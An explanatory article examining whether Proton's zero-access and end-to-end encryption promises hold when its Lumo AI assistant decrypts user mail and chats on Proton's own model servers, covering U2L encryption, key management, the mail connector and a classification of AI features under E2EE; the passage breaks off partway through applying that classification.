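# Zero-access encryption and server-side AI assistants: can a provider let a chatbot read decrypted user data and keep its privacy promises?

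## What do end-to-end and zero-access encryption promise?

Some companies that store mail and files promise customers that nobody at the company can read what they store. An AI assistant can only summarise a message or draft a reply if it has the readable text, and it usually runs on a company's servers rather than on the customer's phone. A provider that makes this promise and also runs an assistant on its own servers must therefore have readable text there that it has said it cannot read.

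Proton is a Swiss company whose mail, file storage and other services hold the data of more than 100 million people. According to its *Privacy Policy*, the company lacks the technical means to read its users' encrypted emails, files, calendar events, passwords and notes. Proton also runs an AI assistant called Lumo, and writes of its design that "we need to provide the LLM with cleartext messages". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind today's chatbots, and cleartext is readable text. Whether both statements can be true depends first on what the encryption does.

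### Keys, and the three states of data

Cryptographers call readable data plaintext, whether it is a message, a photograph or a spreadsheet. Encryption turns plaintext into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back. Encrypted mail generally uses pairs of keys. Each user has a public key, which anyone may know and which can only lock messages, and a private key, which unlocks them. Proton uses OpenPGP, an open standard for mail that works this way.

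*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal test of good encryption. Roughly, someone who has the ciphertext and knows the message's length must still be unable to guess any fact about its content noticeably better than by chance, even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word.

Data is in transit while it crosses a network, at rest while it is stored on a disk, and in use while a program works on it. An ordinary mail service encrypts data in the first two states. It uses TLS (Transport Layer Security) to encrypt the connection between one machine and the next. According to a Proton guide to encryption, the service then decrypts each message on arrival and encrypts it again for storage with keys that the service controls. Someone who steals a disk can't read the messages on it, but the company can open any message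 at any time.

With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), only the sender and the intended recipients hold the keys, and the provider carries ciphertext between them. Zero-access encryption applies to stored data. Only the user can unlock the key to the stored copy, so the provider cannot read that copy even if it handled the plaintext earlier.

| | In transit | On arrival at the provider | At rest with the provider | In use |
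|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail service | TLS on each leg | Readable | Encrypted; the provider has the key | Readable on the provider's servers |
| Zero-access encryption | TLS on each leg | Readable until the provider encrypts it | Encrypted; only the user can unlock the key | Readable on the user's device |
| End-to-end encryption | Encrypted from device to device | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Readable on the sender's and recipients' devices |

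The last column matters most for an assistant. A program needs the plaintext to display or search a message, so neither kind of encryption protects data in use, but both confine that work to the users' own devices.

### Two emails

Suppose Anna and Ben both use Proton Mail, and Anna writes to Ben. Anna's device encrypts the body and attachments with Ben's public key and sends the result to Proton. Proton stores the ciphertext and delivers it to Ben's device, which decrypts it with his private key. The message is end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) because no Proton server ever handles the unencrypted body or attachments.

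Now Ben's dentist writes to him from Gmail. The message travels to Proton over TLS, which ends at Proton's server, so the message is readable there. According to Proton's *Privacy policy* for its mail service, last modified in September 2026, software then scans the message in memory for spam and viruses, encrypts it and writes it to disk. After that, Proton has no technical ability to scan it. The paired keys make this possible because a server can lock a message with Ben's public key without being able to unlock it. Google probably keeps its own copy of the message, as Proton warns.

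Both messages end up as ciphertext in the same mailbox, but Proton could never have read Anna's, while it could have read the dentist's for a moment. Ben has to trust that the server kept no readable copy. For most people, email like the dentist's is probably more common. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, lists four pairings of sender and recipient in its guide to Proton Mail, and only mail between two Proton users gets E2EE by default. Users can extend it to outsiders by using the recipient's OpenPGP key or by locking the message with a password that they share some other way.

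Proton's advertising makes a broader claim than its privacy policy. Its explainer page *What is zero-access encryption?* states that "Proton Mail never has access to your messages", but Proton briefly has access to the dentist's email. The privacy policy limits the claim to "encrypted" emails, and that narrower claim is true of both messages once they are in storage.

### The password and the private key

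Ben wants to read his mail on a phone and a laptop, so both need his private key. Proton stores the key for him, encrypted with his account password, and says it cannot decrypt the key itself. When Ben logs in, his device downloads the encrypted key, decrypts it with the password he types, and uses it to decrypt his mail.

Password managers work on the same principle. *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, a paper by Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes how one of them, Bitwarden, does it. The app on the user's device feeds the master password and the user's email address into a deliberately slow function, which returns a 32-byte master key. The app stretches this into a longer key and uses that to encrypt a randomly chosen key, which protects everything in the vault. The server stores this encrypted key. The master key stays on the device, and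 users prove who they are by sending a hash of it, which the server compares with the value it recorded when they signed up.

Access and security now both depend on the password. If Ben loses it, he also loses his old mail, as Freedom of the Press Foundation cautions. If he picks a weak one, whoever controls the server can keep testing guesses against the locked key. Proton concedes this in a reply to a critique of its architecture, but adds that the slow function it uses, bcrypt, makes guessing difficult. Not every service does this well. *Security Analysis of Chain-FS service* (2025) examined a storage company that advertised a "trustless" design, and found that a malicious server could guess passwords that only just met the minimum length. The service's file-sharing function was worse, because it sent the decryption passwords to the server with no protection beyond TLS.

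Vendors often sell this kind of storage as "zero-knowledge encryption". The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Encrypted storage involves no such proof. The security firm Paragon Initiative Enterprises made this point about SpiderOak, the backup service that popularised the label, and noted that cryptographers call the property SpiderOak had in mind confidentiality.

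This matters because the label doesn't tell customers which attacks the product withstands. Scarlata and colleagues examined three password managers sold as zero-knowledge, with more than 60 million users between them, for attacks that a malicious server could carry out. They found 12 on Bitwarden, 7 on LastPass and 6 on Dashlane, and most of them recovered passwords. Several worked by substituting keys. For example, when a user joined an organisation's shared account, the app accepted a public key from the server without checking whose it was, so a malicious server could supply its own key and open the vault. All three vendors had begun repairs when the paper came out, though LastPass told the researchers that it does not design against a malicious server in general.

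The study did not cover Proton, but the weakness it exposed is general, because a sender who uses the wrong public key encrypts the message for the wrong person. The draft standard *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, Baker and colleagues, 2022) therefore lists integrity and authenticity alongside confidentiality as features of E2EE. Proton addresses the problem with an optional feature called Address Verification, which lets users save a contact's key after checking it, so that their device detects whether the server later supplies a different one.

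### What the encryption guards against

The clearest example is a breach. Intruders who copy the provider's disks get ciphertext and encrypted keys, and would have to guess users' passwords to read the data. A curious employee would have to do the same.

Court orders are a harder test of these promises because a company has to obey them. Proton's *Transparency report* lists 26 legal orders in 2017 and 6,378 in 2023, and the company complied with 5,971 of the 2023 orders. It could hand over account information in those cases, but it says it cannot decrypt emails or files. A company without the key has no readable stored data to hand over, whether or not it is willing to resist an order.

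The encryption also protects stored data if the provider later changes its terms or owners. Knodel and colleagues observe that technology companies have been quietly rewriting their terms of service to let them train AI models on user data they hold. A mail company with the keys could apply new terms to ten years of old messages overnight. Without the keys, the company could not read those messages, even under new terms or new owners, unless it first changed its software and waited for users to run it.

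### What it never covered

Proton can see more than the addresses it needs to deliver mail. Its mail policy lists the sender's and recipient's addresses, the IP address (the network address) an incoming message came from, attachment names, the times of sending and receipt, and the subject line. Proton encrypts subject lines in storage, but not end to end. Since people put the gist of a message in its subject, this reveals more than readers might expect from the word "metadata".

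Investigators have used such records. In a case that Schneier on Security (2026) discussed in March, Proton gave the Swiss authorities payment data for an account linked to protests against a police training centre in Atlanta. The Swiss passed the data to the FBI, which used it to identify the person behind the account, according to the court record cited in 404 Media's *Proton Mail Helped FBI Unmask Anonymous ‘Stop Cop City’ Protester*. Earlier, a Swiss court order had required Proton to start logging the IP address of a French climate activist. Neither disclosure involved message content, so neither broke the encryption promise, but both users may have expected the promise to cover more than it did.

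Encryption does not protect a user's data if their device is compromised. If malware on Ben's laptop records his keystrokes, it gets his password, which can be used to decrypt his data. Proton calls this the most common type of compromise and does not claim to prevent it.

The claim that a provider cannot read a user's mail also depends on the provider supplying honest code, whether in an app or on a web page. Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that anyone who uses Proton Mail in a browser receives the encryption code afresh from Proton's servers at each login. A court or an intruder could in principle make those servers give one chosen user a version that sends the password back. Scarlata and colleagues leave this attack out of their study as trivial, and argue that a vendor would run a great risk by trying it, since code audits could expose it and a digitally signed app would be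 lasting proof of misconduct. That argument works well for apps that people download once and researchers can take apart, but it is weaker for a web page that a server can alter for a single visitor.

Finally, a recipient can show a message to anyone. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), describes the guarantee as keeping plaintext from everyone except the participants and "anyone the participants or their devices choose to share it with". Green calls that last part the Big Asterisk. It covers forwarding a message and pasting one into a chatbot. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a letter in code, whose recipient can always show the decoded version to somebody else. They add that the digital case is worse, because the recipient of a letter has to decide to show it, whereas a provider can set up its app to send plaintext elsewhere without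 the user doing anything.

An assistant for encrypted mail can work without breaking any encryption, because Ben's device already has the readable message and can pass it on.

### Why a model needs the plaintext

A language model is in effect a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers so that the calculation predicts how a piece of text will continue. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes from them how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. If Ben asks for a summary of the dentist's email, that email is part of the input, and the summary depends on its words and their order.

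Ciphertext preserves none of that, because by the formal test above, no feasible computation can extract anything about a message from its ciphertext except the length. A language model is a feasible computation, so if one could summarise an encrypted email, the encryption would be broken. Researchers have built schemes that let a server compute on encrypted data, but these are still far too slow for a chatbot. So a device that can already decrypt the message has to pass the plaintext to wherever the model runs.

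## What happens to an email when the provider's assistant reads it?

Lumo's models run on what Proton describes as "servers exclusively controlled by Proton". Proton AG, which also makes the mail software, operates them, according to Proton's *Lumo Privacy Policy*. So if Ben wants a summary of the dentist's email, his laptop has to send one of Proton's servers a readable copy of a message that Proton stores in a form it cannot read.

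Proton published its method for doing this in 2025 and named it user-to-Lumo (U2L) encryption. It is meant to keep the text from every Proton machine except those running the model, which can't work without it.

### From Ben's laptop to the model and back

Suppose Ben opens the dentist's email, copies the text into Lumo and asks for a summary. According to Proton's description of the design, the text then travels as follows.

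1. Ben's laptop has already downloaded the encrypted email and decrypted it with his private key. Nobody at Proton can read the text at this point.
2. When Ben presses send, the Lumo app makes a new AES key for this one request and encrypts his question and the email with it. AES is a symmetric cipher, which means that the same key locks and unlocks the text. So far only the laptop has that key.
3. The app fetches the model server's public key, a PGP key that Proton publishes ahead of time, and encrypts the AES key with it. From now on, anyone with the matching private key can read the request. By design, only the model server has it.
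4. The laptop sends the encrypted text, the encrypted AES key and an identifying number called the request ID to Proton over TLS. Ben's internet provider can read none of it.
5. TLS ends at the edge of Proton's network. The request passes through load balancers, Lumo's backend application and message queues. These systems cannot read it either, because they have no key to the inner layer of encryption.
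6. The model server recovers the AES key with its private key, decrypts the text and runs the model on it. The email is now readable in the memory of a Proton machine, and whoever controls that machine could technically read it.
7. The model produces its answer one token at a time. The server encrypts each packet of tokens with the same AES key and returns it by the same route. Only Ben's laptop can decrypt it on the way back.
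8. The server discards the request after answering and, according to Proton, logs nothing.

Proton uses two kinds of key because public-key encryption is slow on long texts. It encrypts the text with AES and uses public-key encryption only on the short AES key, as most systems of this sort do. To guard against tampering, Proton ties the ciphertext to the request ID using AEAD (authenticated encryption with associated data). Decryption fails if anyone has altered the ciphertext or attached it to a different ID. An intruder inside Proton's network could therefore block Ben's answer but could not replace it undetected with someone else's.

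Outsiders can check some of this. *Exploring Proton Lumo's "Zero Access Encryption"*, a blog post from the week of Lumo's launch in 2025, describes the traffic seen in a browser's network panel. The message left the browser already encrypted, underneath TLS, and the answer came back as a stream of separately encrypted tokens. That fits Proton's description, which came out afterwards. But the traffic shows only what the user's device sends and receives, not what the model server does with the text after decrypting it.

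U2L is still an improvement on the usual arrangement. Most chatbots rely on TLS alone, which protects a message only until it reaches the company's servers. The readable text may then pass through half a dozen systems, any of which could log it. In Proton's design, those systems handle only ciphertext, so a log entry or a break-in at the message queue exposes nothing readable.

Proton has stuck to this principle elsewhere in Lumo. In October 2026 it added a canvas where users can write documents with the assistant and export them. According to Releasebot's *Lumo Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Proton's product announcements, Proton considered making PDFs on a server but rejected the idea because that would have sent the unencrypted document to "another backend". The model server is a backend that already receives the unencrypted text. Lumo instead converts documents on the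 user's device, which means that PDFs saved straight to Proton's file storage have no selectable text.

Proton says it chose the name U2L instead of calling the system end-to-end encryption to avoid misunderstanding. It argues that the older term could apply, with Ben at one end and Lumo at the other, but concedes that "this is not the regular definition." Under the regular definition, the provider has no key, but here Proton holds one on the model server. People disagree about whether using that key for a few seconds counts as access.

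### Where the conversation goes afterwards

The model server does not keep the request, so Proton stores the conversation separately in case Ben wants to find the summary again next week. Once the answer is complete, the app closes the U2L connection. It then encrypts the question and answer again under a different key and sends them to Proton's data centres, without involving the model server.

Symmetric keys called Conversation Keys encrypt the messages, attachments and metadata of each conversation. A Master Key, unique to Ben, encrypts the Conversation Keys. His PGP keypair protects the Master Key, and his account password unlocks the keypair. When he reopens a chat, his device uses the password to unlock each key in turn and then decrypts the text. Proton stores all of these keys in locked form but does not have the password, so it cannot unlock them.

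This is why Proton calls the history zero-access. It also says that this part meets the traditional definition of end-to-end encryption, because the user is at both ends. Ben's device encrypts the text, and only his devices can decrypt it. The browser also keeps a copy of the conversation on his laptop, encrypted the same way, so a thief who takes the hard drive gets ciphertext. The canvas works in much the same way. According to Releasebot's copy of the October announcement, Lumo saves an extra encrypted copy of each document's latest version so that Ben's device can list all his documents without Proton's servers being able to read them.

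The label is a fair description of the storage. But a Proton server handled the readable text of both the chat and the dentist's original email before Proton stored encrypted copies, and Ben has to trust that the server kept nothing else.

Proton does not clearly separate storage from processing in its marketing. On its page for *Lumo*, it calls the product "the zero-access encrypted AI assistant", although the term applies to the saved chats and not to the assistant's processing. On the same page, Proton states that "Lumo saves nothing on our servers". Taken literally, that is false, because Proton's servers store the encrypted chat history. If the model server behaves as Proton describes, however, no readable copies are saved.

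Ben now has two stored copies of the dentist's email, one in his mailbox and one in his chat history. Both are encrypted, but deleting the first does not delete the second.

### Every question resends the conversation

A server that keeps nothing between requests has no record of what Ben asked earlier, so the app sends the full conversation again with each new message. If Ben then asks when the appointment is, the second request contains the dentist's email, his first question, Lumo's summary and the new question.

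Each request repeats the earlier messages in the conversation. The first request carries one message, the second carries three (question, answer, question), the third carries five, and so on. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², so a conversation with *n* questions sends *n*² messages to the model server. After ten questions, the server has decrypted the dentist's email ten times and handled 100 messages, although the conversation is only 20 messages long.

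*Exploring Proton Lumo's "Zero Access Encryption"* confirms that earlier turns from both sides are sent again with each new message. Proton says the conversation is sent "from top to bottom", but there must be some upper limit, because every model can take in only so much text at once. The paper's author asked Lumo how many turns are sent, and its answer was typically 10 to 20. The author did not test that figure, and a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence.

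Ben's conversation has to be resent with each new question because the server doesn't keep it. If the server held the conversation while waiting for his next question, a readable copy, or one the server could decrypt, would sit on a Proton machine for minutes or days. Proton's choice looks better for privacy, but it means that someone who captures and decrypts a single request late in a conversation gets nearly everything said before it, including any email Ben pasted in at the start.

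A saved chat also becomes readable on the model server again when the user continues it. Proton cannot read Ben's saved conversation from March as long as he leaves it alone. If he reopens it in December and adds a question, his device decrypts the history and sends it back to that server.

### One key for every user

Proton describes the model server's key as "a public, static PGP key for all clients". Every Lumo user's device encrypts to the same key, which does not change between requests.

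Suppose an attacker records encrypted traffic for a year and then steals the server's private key. The attacker can use that key to recover the AES key inside each recorded request, and then use the AES key to decrypt both the question and the answer. This design therefore lacks forward secrecy, the property that stealing a long-term key does not expose past traffic.

The outer layer of TLS limits who could do this. In the current version of TLS, two machines agree on a temporary key for each connection and delete it afterwards, so somebody who taps Ben's internet line and later obtains Lumo's private key still can't get through the TLS layer. The recording would have to be made inside Proton's network, past the point where TLS ends, by an intruder, a dishonest employee, or Proton itself acting under a legal order. U2L is meant to shut out these same parties, so the weakness matters more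 than it would if only outsiders could exploit it.

Ben's own mail key is also long-lived, and a thief who got it could open years of his email. But that key belongs to one person, while Lumo's belongs to a service with tens of millions of users, according to a September 2026 Proton announcement reproduced by Releasebot. The usual remedy is to replace the key often and destroy the old one. If Proton did that every day, a theft would expose at most a day's recordings. Proton's description of U2L mentions no such schedule.

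A second problem is that Ben's device has to trust whatever key the app fetches from Proton. If someone in control of Proton's servers supplied a different key, the app would encrypt Ben's request so that the wrong machine could read it, just as the password managers in the USENIX study accepted keys that a malicious server had substituted. A static key has a small advantage here, because every user should receive the same one and researchers could compare the keys they received. Proton does not describe any such check in the app.

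If the key is genuine, encryption ensures that only a holder of the private key can read the request, but not that the private key is on only one server or that the software deletes what it reads.

Outsiders can't settle this by reading the code either. Is It Really FOSS?, a site that checks whether products sold as open source really are, reviewed Lumo and found no public source code for the service itself, including the part that deals directly with the language models. It cites the European Open Source AI Index, which found code only for the mobile and web apps and compared Proton's claim to calling Windows open source because one of its accessories is. Proton's Lumo page nevertheless describes the code as "fully open source, so anyone can independently verify" that it is private. People can verify that the app encrypts Ben's message before sending it, but they have to trust Proton that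 the server doesn't keep it.

One Proton customer made the same complaint on the company's feedback forum, writing in *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference* that privacy during inference rests on "policy and trust, not cryptographic enforcement". The customer asks Proton to move the models into trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated areas that could let Ben's device check what code the server runs before sending it any data.

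### From drafts to the whole mailbox

Pasting is the simplest way to get an email to an AI model at Proton, but Proton has been integrating its models more closely with Proton Mail since 2024. It started with Scribe, a writing tool in the email composer. Scribe drafts an email from a short instruction, or proofreads, shortens or formalises one the user has written. Because it works on what the user is writing, it generally needs much less mail from other people than a summariser does.

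Scribe also lets users choose, on first use, whether to run it on Proton's servers or on their own device. Proton does not describe this choice for Lumo.

| | On Proton's servers | On the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text goes | To Proton, encrypted in transit and deleted after use | Nowhere |
| Languages | Nine | English only |
| Hardware | Any device | 8 GB of memory, plus an Apple M-series chip or a Windows PC with a suitable graphics card |
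| Download | None | A 3.8 GB model |

Proton recommends running Scribe on its servers for most people because that is faster and works on any device, but only the local option keeps all readable text on the computer. Engadget's *Proton Mail now has a privacy-focused AI writing assistant* presented the servers as the fallback for people whose systems can't run the model, which makes the local version sound more standard than Proton's own advice does. For the server version, "encrypted in transit" is a looser promise than the one Proton makes for Lumo, since ordinary TLS would satisfy it. Users can make an exception to deletion when they rate a draft, by ticking a box that sends Proton the prompt and response along with the rating.

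When Lumo arrived in 2025, it had no connection to the mailbox, which was good for privacy but inconvenient for users. In a *Feature Request* on Proton's forum, one customer complained that copying emails across by hand "defeats the purpose entirely", but did not want to give Lumo access to the whole mailbox either. The customer proposed a compromise, such as a private address to which users could forward the threads they wanted help with, which would let them choose each message that went to the model.

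Proton was apparently working on a more ambitious assistant. On 26 August 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that someone had found traces of a Lumo mail agent in Proton's public code. Belfiore (2026), in *Proton Mail dopé à l'IA*, checked several of the code changes and judged the finding sound. The traces pointed to an agent that could act on messages, change settings and write mail-sorting rules in the Sieve language, with confirmation steps for the user. Unreleased code is evidence of what a company is building, but it may never become a product, so it can't establish how such an agent would handle the text of an email.

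Proton released Lumo Desktop for Windows, macOS and Linux on 17 November. Its Connectors let Lumo work with local files, Google Drive, other services and Proton Mail. Users decide which actions Lumo may take on its own and which need approval.

### Where the mail connector decrypts

Proton's announcement of the app, as Releasebot reproduces it, describes the mail connector's route only as "Proton Mail, through Proton Mail Bridge". It does not specify where the mail is decrypted or what text goes to Proton's servers. The assurances under the heading "Connect everything, expose nothing" cover training, advertising, the encryption of chat history and the protection of Swiss law, but not what happens to an email while Lumo is working on it.

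The first half of the email's route depends on Bridge, an older Proton product that decrypts mail for programs such as Outlook and Thunderbird, which can't do it themselves. Bridge runs in the background on the user's computer, where it downloads the encrypted messages, decrypts them and passes them on through a local mail server, as SourceForge's *Proton Mail Bridge* explains. Flathub's *Proton Mail Bridge*, a Linux app store entry, likewise describes mail being decrypted as it enters the computer and encrypted as it leaves. Lumo Desktop appears to take the place of Outlook, so the decryption almost certainly happens on Ben's own machine, and nothing suggests that Proton's servers get his private key.

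*Proton's Lumo is Finally Useful and Gives Us Hope* (Rudra, 2026) describes setup steps that fit this. Rudra, a journalist who set up the connector the day after its release, had to install Bridge (which requires a paid plan), sign in, copy Bridge's mailbox details into Lumo and wait a long while for the mail to sync.

The second half of the route takes more inference. Is It Really FOSS? quotes Proton as saying that Lumo's models run "exclusively on servers Proton controls", and Proton's announcement does not mention a model that runs on the desktop. Rudra found that the app is the Lumo web app in a new window, with added parts that interact with the computer. *Proton's Lumo AI chatbot is now available on Linux desktops* (Sneddon, 2026) says the app probes the contents of local files on the computer and parses them remotely. If mail works the same way, as seems very likely, Bridge decrypts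 Ben's messages on his laptop and Lumo Desktop sends the text of the ones it needs to Proton's model server. It presumably uses U2L encryption to send them, as the web app does, though the announcement does not confirm this.

Proton's announcement doesn't make clear how much email text the app sends to the model or saves. Ben knows exactly what he is sending when he pastes in the dentist's email, but if he asks for a summary of his week, software chooses the messages. It might search on the laptop and send only the matching messages, or it might first send the model a long list of senders and subject lines to pick from. The messages the model reads may also become part of the conversation. The app would then have to send them again with every follow-up question, and might also save them in the chat history.

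Rudra's test gives some idea of the scale. Asked what it could do, Lumo replied that it could list, search, draft and send emails but could not read attachments or manage folders. (This is again a chatbot describing itself. In the same test, it said it had replaced a scheduled task, but both the old and new tasks were still active.) Rudra then asked for a summary of all the press releases from the past two weeks, excluding replies. The summary was good and included two releases that Rudra had not yet read. If the model ran where Proton says its models run, a Proton server had processed the text of those two emails before Rudra read them.

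Scheduled tasks run without the user having to send anything. Proton suggests a weekly summary of messages that need a reply, and a screenshot in Goodtech's *Lumo Desktop* shows a task that summarises important Proton Mail messages every morning at eight. Once Ben had set this up, new mail would go to the model server each day without his choosing any of it, including messages from people who had never written to him.

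Anna's emails would be sent with the rest. Once Bridge has decrypted the mailbox, her message is ordinary text like the dentist's, and there is no technical reason for Lumo Desktop to treat it differently. Her device encrypted the message so that no Proton server could read it on its way to Ben, but if it is included in his morning summary, a Proton server decrypts it.

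## Does brief decryption on a server count as access by the provider?

Proton has no key that opens Anna's email in Ben's mailbox, so it cannot read the email stored there. It could read the email while the model server summarises it, but promises not to. Disagreements about Lumo's privacy are mostly about how much that change matters.

A provider that doesn't have the key cannot read encrypted user data. If it can read the data but promises not to, privacy depends on how its staff behave, whether its software works as described, and whether anyone forces or tricks the company into breaking the promise. IntelTechniques' *Extreme Privacy Update* (2025), a guide to encrypted email, warns of malicious employees, criminal hackers and court orders. None of these can get more than ciphertext from a provider without the key, but a promise not to read the data doesn't stop them.

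"Cannot" isn't absolute either. Proton could send Ben's laptop an altered app, though a researcher might notice. Proton could read the copy on the model server just by changing software on its own machine, where no outsider would see the change.

Cryptographers often test a design by imagining an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows every agreed step while its operator tries to learn whatever the data reveals. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) applies this test to an experimental system in which the user's device keeps the secret key and the server runs Llama 3, one of Meta's language models, on encrypted data. A curious operator of that system sees only the encrypted data, but one running Lumo's model server sees the whole prompt, because decrypting it is one of the agreed steps.

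### Four meanings of "access"

People say a provider has "access" when it stores ciphertext, holds a working key, handles plaintext for a few seconds, or keeps a readable copy. A provider can do some of these without the others.

| | Stores ciphertext | Has a working key | Handles plaintext | Keeps a readable copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's email in Ben's mailbox | Yes | No | No | No |
| The dentist's email as it arrives from Gmail | Not yet | Yes, for the TLS connection | Yes | No, according to Proton |
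| The dentist's email in Ben's mailbox | Yes | No | No | No |
| Either email in a request to Lumo | Only in passing | Yes, on the model server | Yes | No, according to Proton |
| Any email at an ordinary provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can make one at any time |

iPhone in Canada's *Proton’s New ‘Lumo’ AI Assistant Keeps Your Data Private* (2025) told readers that not even Proton's own systems can read the data passing through its servers. That is true of the load balancers and message queues, but false of the model server, which has a key and uses it.

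Lumo's stored chat history can be zero-access even if the text was first readable on a Proton server. In *Proton markets Lumo as "open source"*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, one member disputed this. Another replied that the term only ever covered data at rest, and that Proton uses it for mail because it can't guarantee that mail is end-to-end encrypted. But a third member pointed to Proton's own definition, under which "only you, the data owner, have the technical ability to read your data". That covers the data itself, not just the stored copy, so the critics can fairly object to the definition.

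Someone in the same discussion asked what the point of zero-access storage is if Proton must have the cleartext first. It limits what an intruder can take. Someone who controls the model server for an hour gets the requests that arrive in that hour, including the earlier conversation sent with each one, but with the same control of an ordinary mail service they could copy every message its customers have kept.

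Even so, "a few seconds" applies only to the plaintext. Lumo's static key lasts longer, and anyone who stole it could decrypt any requests they had recorded earlier.

### Ben chose to send it

One defence of Lumo is that E2EE has already served its purpose by the time Ben asks for a summary. Matthew Green takes this view of the technical guarantee on the blog *A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering*. Encrypted messaging delivers data securely but does not control what happens next. Users can take screenshots, make unencrypted backups, paste messages onto Twitter or hand over a phone in a lawsuit without the encryption having failed. On this view, Anna's email reached Ben's laptop without anyone reading it on the way, and what he does with it is between him and Anna.

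Knodel and colleagues are stricter than Green on most of this, but they agree that a user who copies messages into an AI assistant does not violate E2EE confidentiality. The user may still be breaking a social norm.

Ben's request also has an intended recipient, the model. If he wrote to Proton's support desk, nobody would object that Proton had read his letter. Proton's *lumo security model* makes a similar argument by calling the user one "end" and Lumo the other. Knodel and colleagues accept a version of this argument in an appendix to their paper, where they say that what users address to the service provider is not sensitive from that provider's point of view.

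The stored copies stay encrypted throughout. If the model server discards the request as described, Proton is no more able to read Anna's email afterward than it was before.

### Proton owns the machine

The difficulty is that when Ben sends the email to Lumo, the text goes to a machine that belongs to Proton, the company the encryption was meant to shut out. If he forwarded it to his sister instead, she would get a copy and Proton still couldn't read it.

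Green also distinguishes the technical guarantee from what a company promises its customers. He imagines an iPhone that receives messages securely and then uploads the plaintext to other Apple servers, where Apple can decrypt it. Apple would still be using E2EE "in the dullest technical sense", but Green asks whether it would be keeping its promise that it can't decrypt the data. He also imagines a WhatsApp group where one member turns on a service that uploads everybody's messages to WhatsApp. The others still see a notice about encryption, and Green asks whether it still describes how WhatsApp treats their data. He treats these as questions of informed consent and doesn't settle them. Lumo's mail connector closely resembles the imagined iPhone, because Ben's laptop receives and decrypts the mail and then very likely sends it to a different Proton server that can also decrypt it.

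If any disclosure made by the user's device were acceptable, a provider could program its app to upload every message to the company and still advertise E2EE. Knodel and colleagues raise this possibility and answer that encryption is still worth having, because a company that chooses it has a reputation to protect and experts watch popular apps closely enough to catch such uploads. The value of E2EE therefore depends partly on the provider choosing not to collect the plaintext some other way.

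This is also why they treat a built-in assistant differently from pasting into ChatGPT. OpenAI never promised Anna or Ben that it couldn't read their mail. Pasting is also one person's act on one occasion, whereas a built-in feature makes the same disclosure routine, and the company that sells the encryption encourages it.

E2EE also prevents the provider from reading user data, but Lumo makes that possible again during inference. *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a customer's post, argues that anyone with access to the server, including Proton's staff, can get at a prompt while the model is processing it. That follows from Proton's design, though it isn't evidence that any employee has looked. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) says more generally that data loses its E2EE protection when it is sent to the cloud for AI processing, and separately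 that a customer-service chat loses it when a business copies the chat into an outside customer database. Lumo's case is harder to excuse than the customer-service one because the customer always meant the business to read the chat, whereas Anna never meant Proton to read her email, and Ben's permission to send it to Lumo doesn't count as hers.

Proton does have access during inference, in the ordinary sense, just as a cleaner with a key for Tuesday mornings has access to the flat then, even if he never opens a drawer. Ben's permission makes the access authorised, and Proton keeps it short by discarding the text. But while the model is running, the claim "Proton cannot read this email" is false for the copy on the server.

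### Who is a third party?

Knodel and colleagues give the most detailed rules for deciding such cases. They define a third party as anyone who is neither the sender nor the intended recipient of a piece of content. The company that carries Alice's message to Bob is therefore a third party to it, and so is any contractor the company hires. There is one exception. If Alice asks a cloud assistant called Hal about this evening's weather, the company that runs Hal is not a third party to her question.

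This exception does not cover everything a user sends to Lumo. Alice's question about the weather contains nothing from Bob, but Ben's request contains both his own question and Anna's email. The definition applies to each separately. Proton is not a third party to the question, because Ben addressed it to Lumo, but it is still a third party to the email, because Anna addressed that to Ben.

It also matters how the email gets to the assistant. When the paper came out in 2025, WhatsApp users could reach Meta AI through a search bar, in a one-to-one chat, or by typing "@Meta AI" in a conversation with other people. Knodel and colleagues are mainly concerned about the last of these. In the other two, the assistant gets only what the user types to it, so they are generally not concerned about such standalone features unless the provider gives the impression that the feature itself has E2EE.

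Lumo was a standalone chat until the mail connector made it an integrated assistant. It can search the mailbox, which gives it more access than Meta AI had in group conversations, where Meta AI could read only messages that mentioned it and replies to those messages.

### Five categories, from strict E2EE to none

Knodel and colleagues then sort whole applications by how well they keep third parties away from content that the provider presents as end-to-end encrypted.

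| Category | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict E2EE | No third party ever sees or uses the content, whatever the settings | No major app |
| 2. E2EE in current practice | The same, except for small and common features that each user can switch off | Signal, WhatsApp |
| 3. E2EE with opt out | Users can get protection this strong, but it is off by default or they can turn it off | Zoom |
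| 4. E2EE options available | E2EE covers some features, and no setting extends it to all the main content | Telegram |
| 5. No E2EE | None of the above | An app that encrypts messages only between the user and the server |

Adding an AI assistant that is fully compatible with E2EE doesn't change an app's category. With any other assistant, an app in Category 1 or 2 drops to Category 3 if the assistant is off by default or users can switch it off for the whole app. It drops to Category 4 if the assistant is on by default and users can switch it off only in particular places, such as individual chats. If users can't switch it off at all, the app drops to Category 5.

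The new category applies to the whole app, so even people who never turn the assistant on are now using a Category 3 app. One reason to classify the whole app, even when the provider has a careful opt-in, is that Anna can leave Lumo off and still have her mail decrypted on a Proton server because Ben turned it on. Knodel and colleagues also value giving everyone E2EE by default, because using it can draw attention to people if only some have it.

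### Applying the test to Lumo's mail connector

Suppose Ben has connected his mailbox and Lumo is about to summarise Anna's email. Proton tells its users that mail between them is end-to-end encrypted, so the email counts as protected content. So does anything derived from it, including the summary or a label like "needs a reply". Knodel and colleagues would assess the assistant on four considerations.

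1. **Where the model runs.** A model on Ben's own laptop would be fully compatible with E2EE, and the assessment could end here. Lumo's models run on Proton's servers, so it continues.
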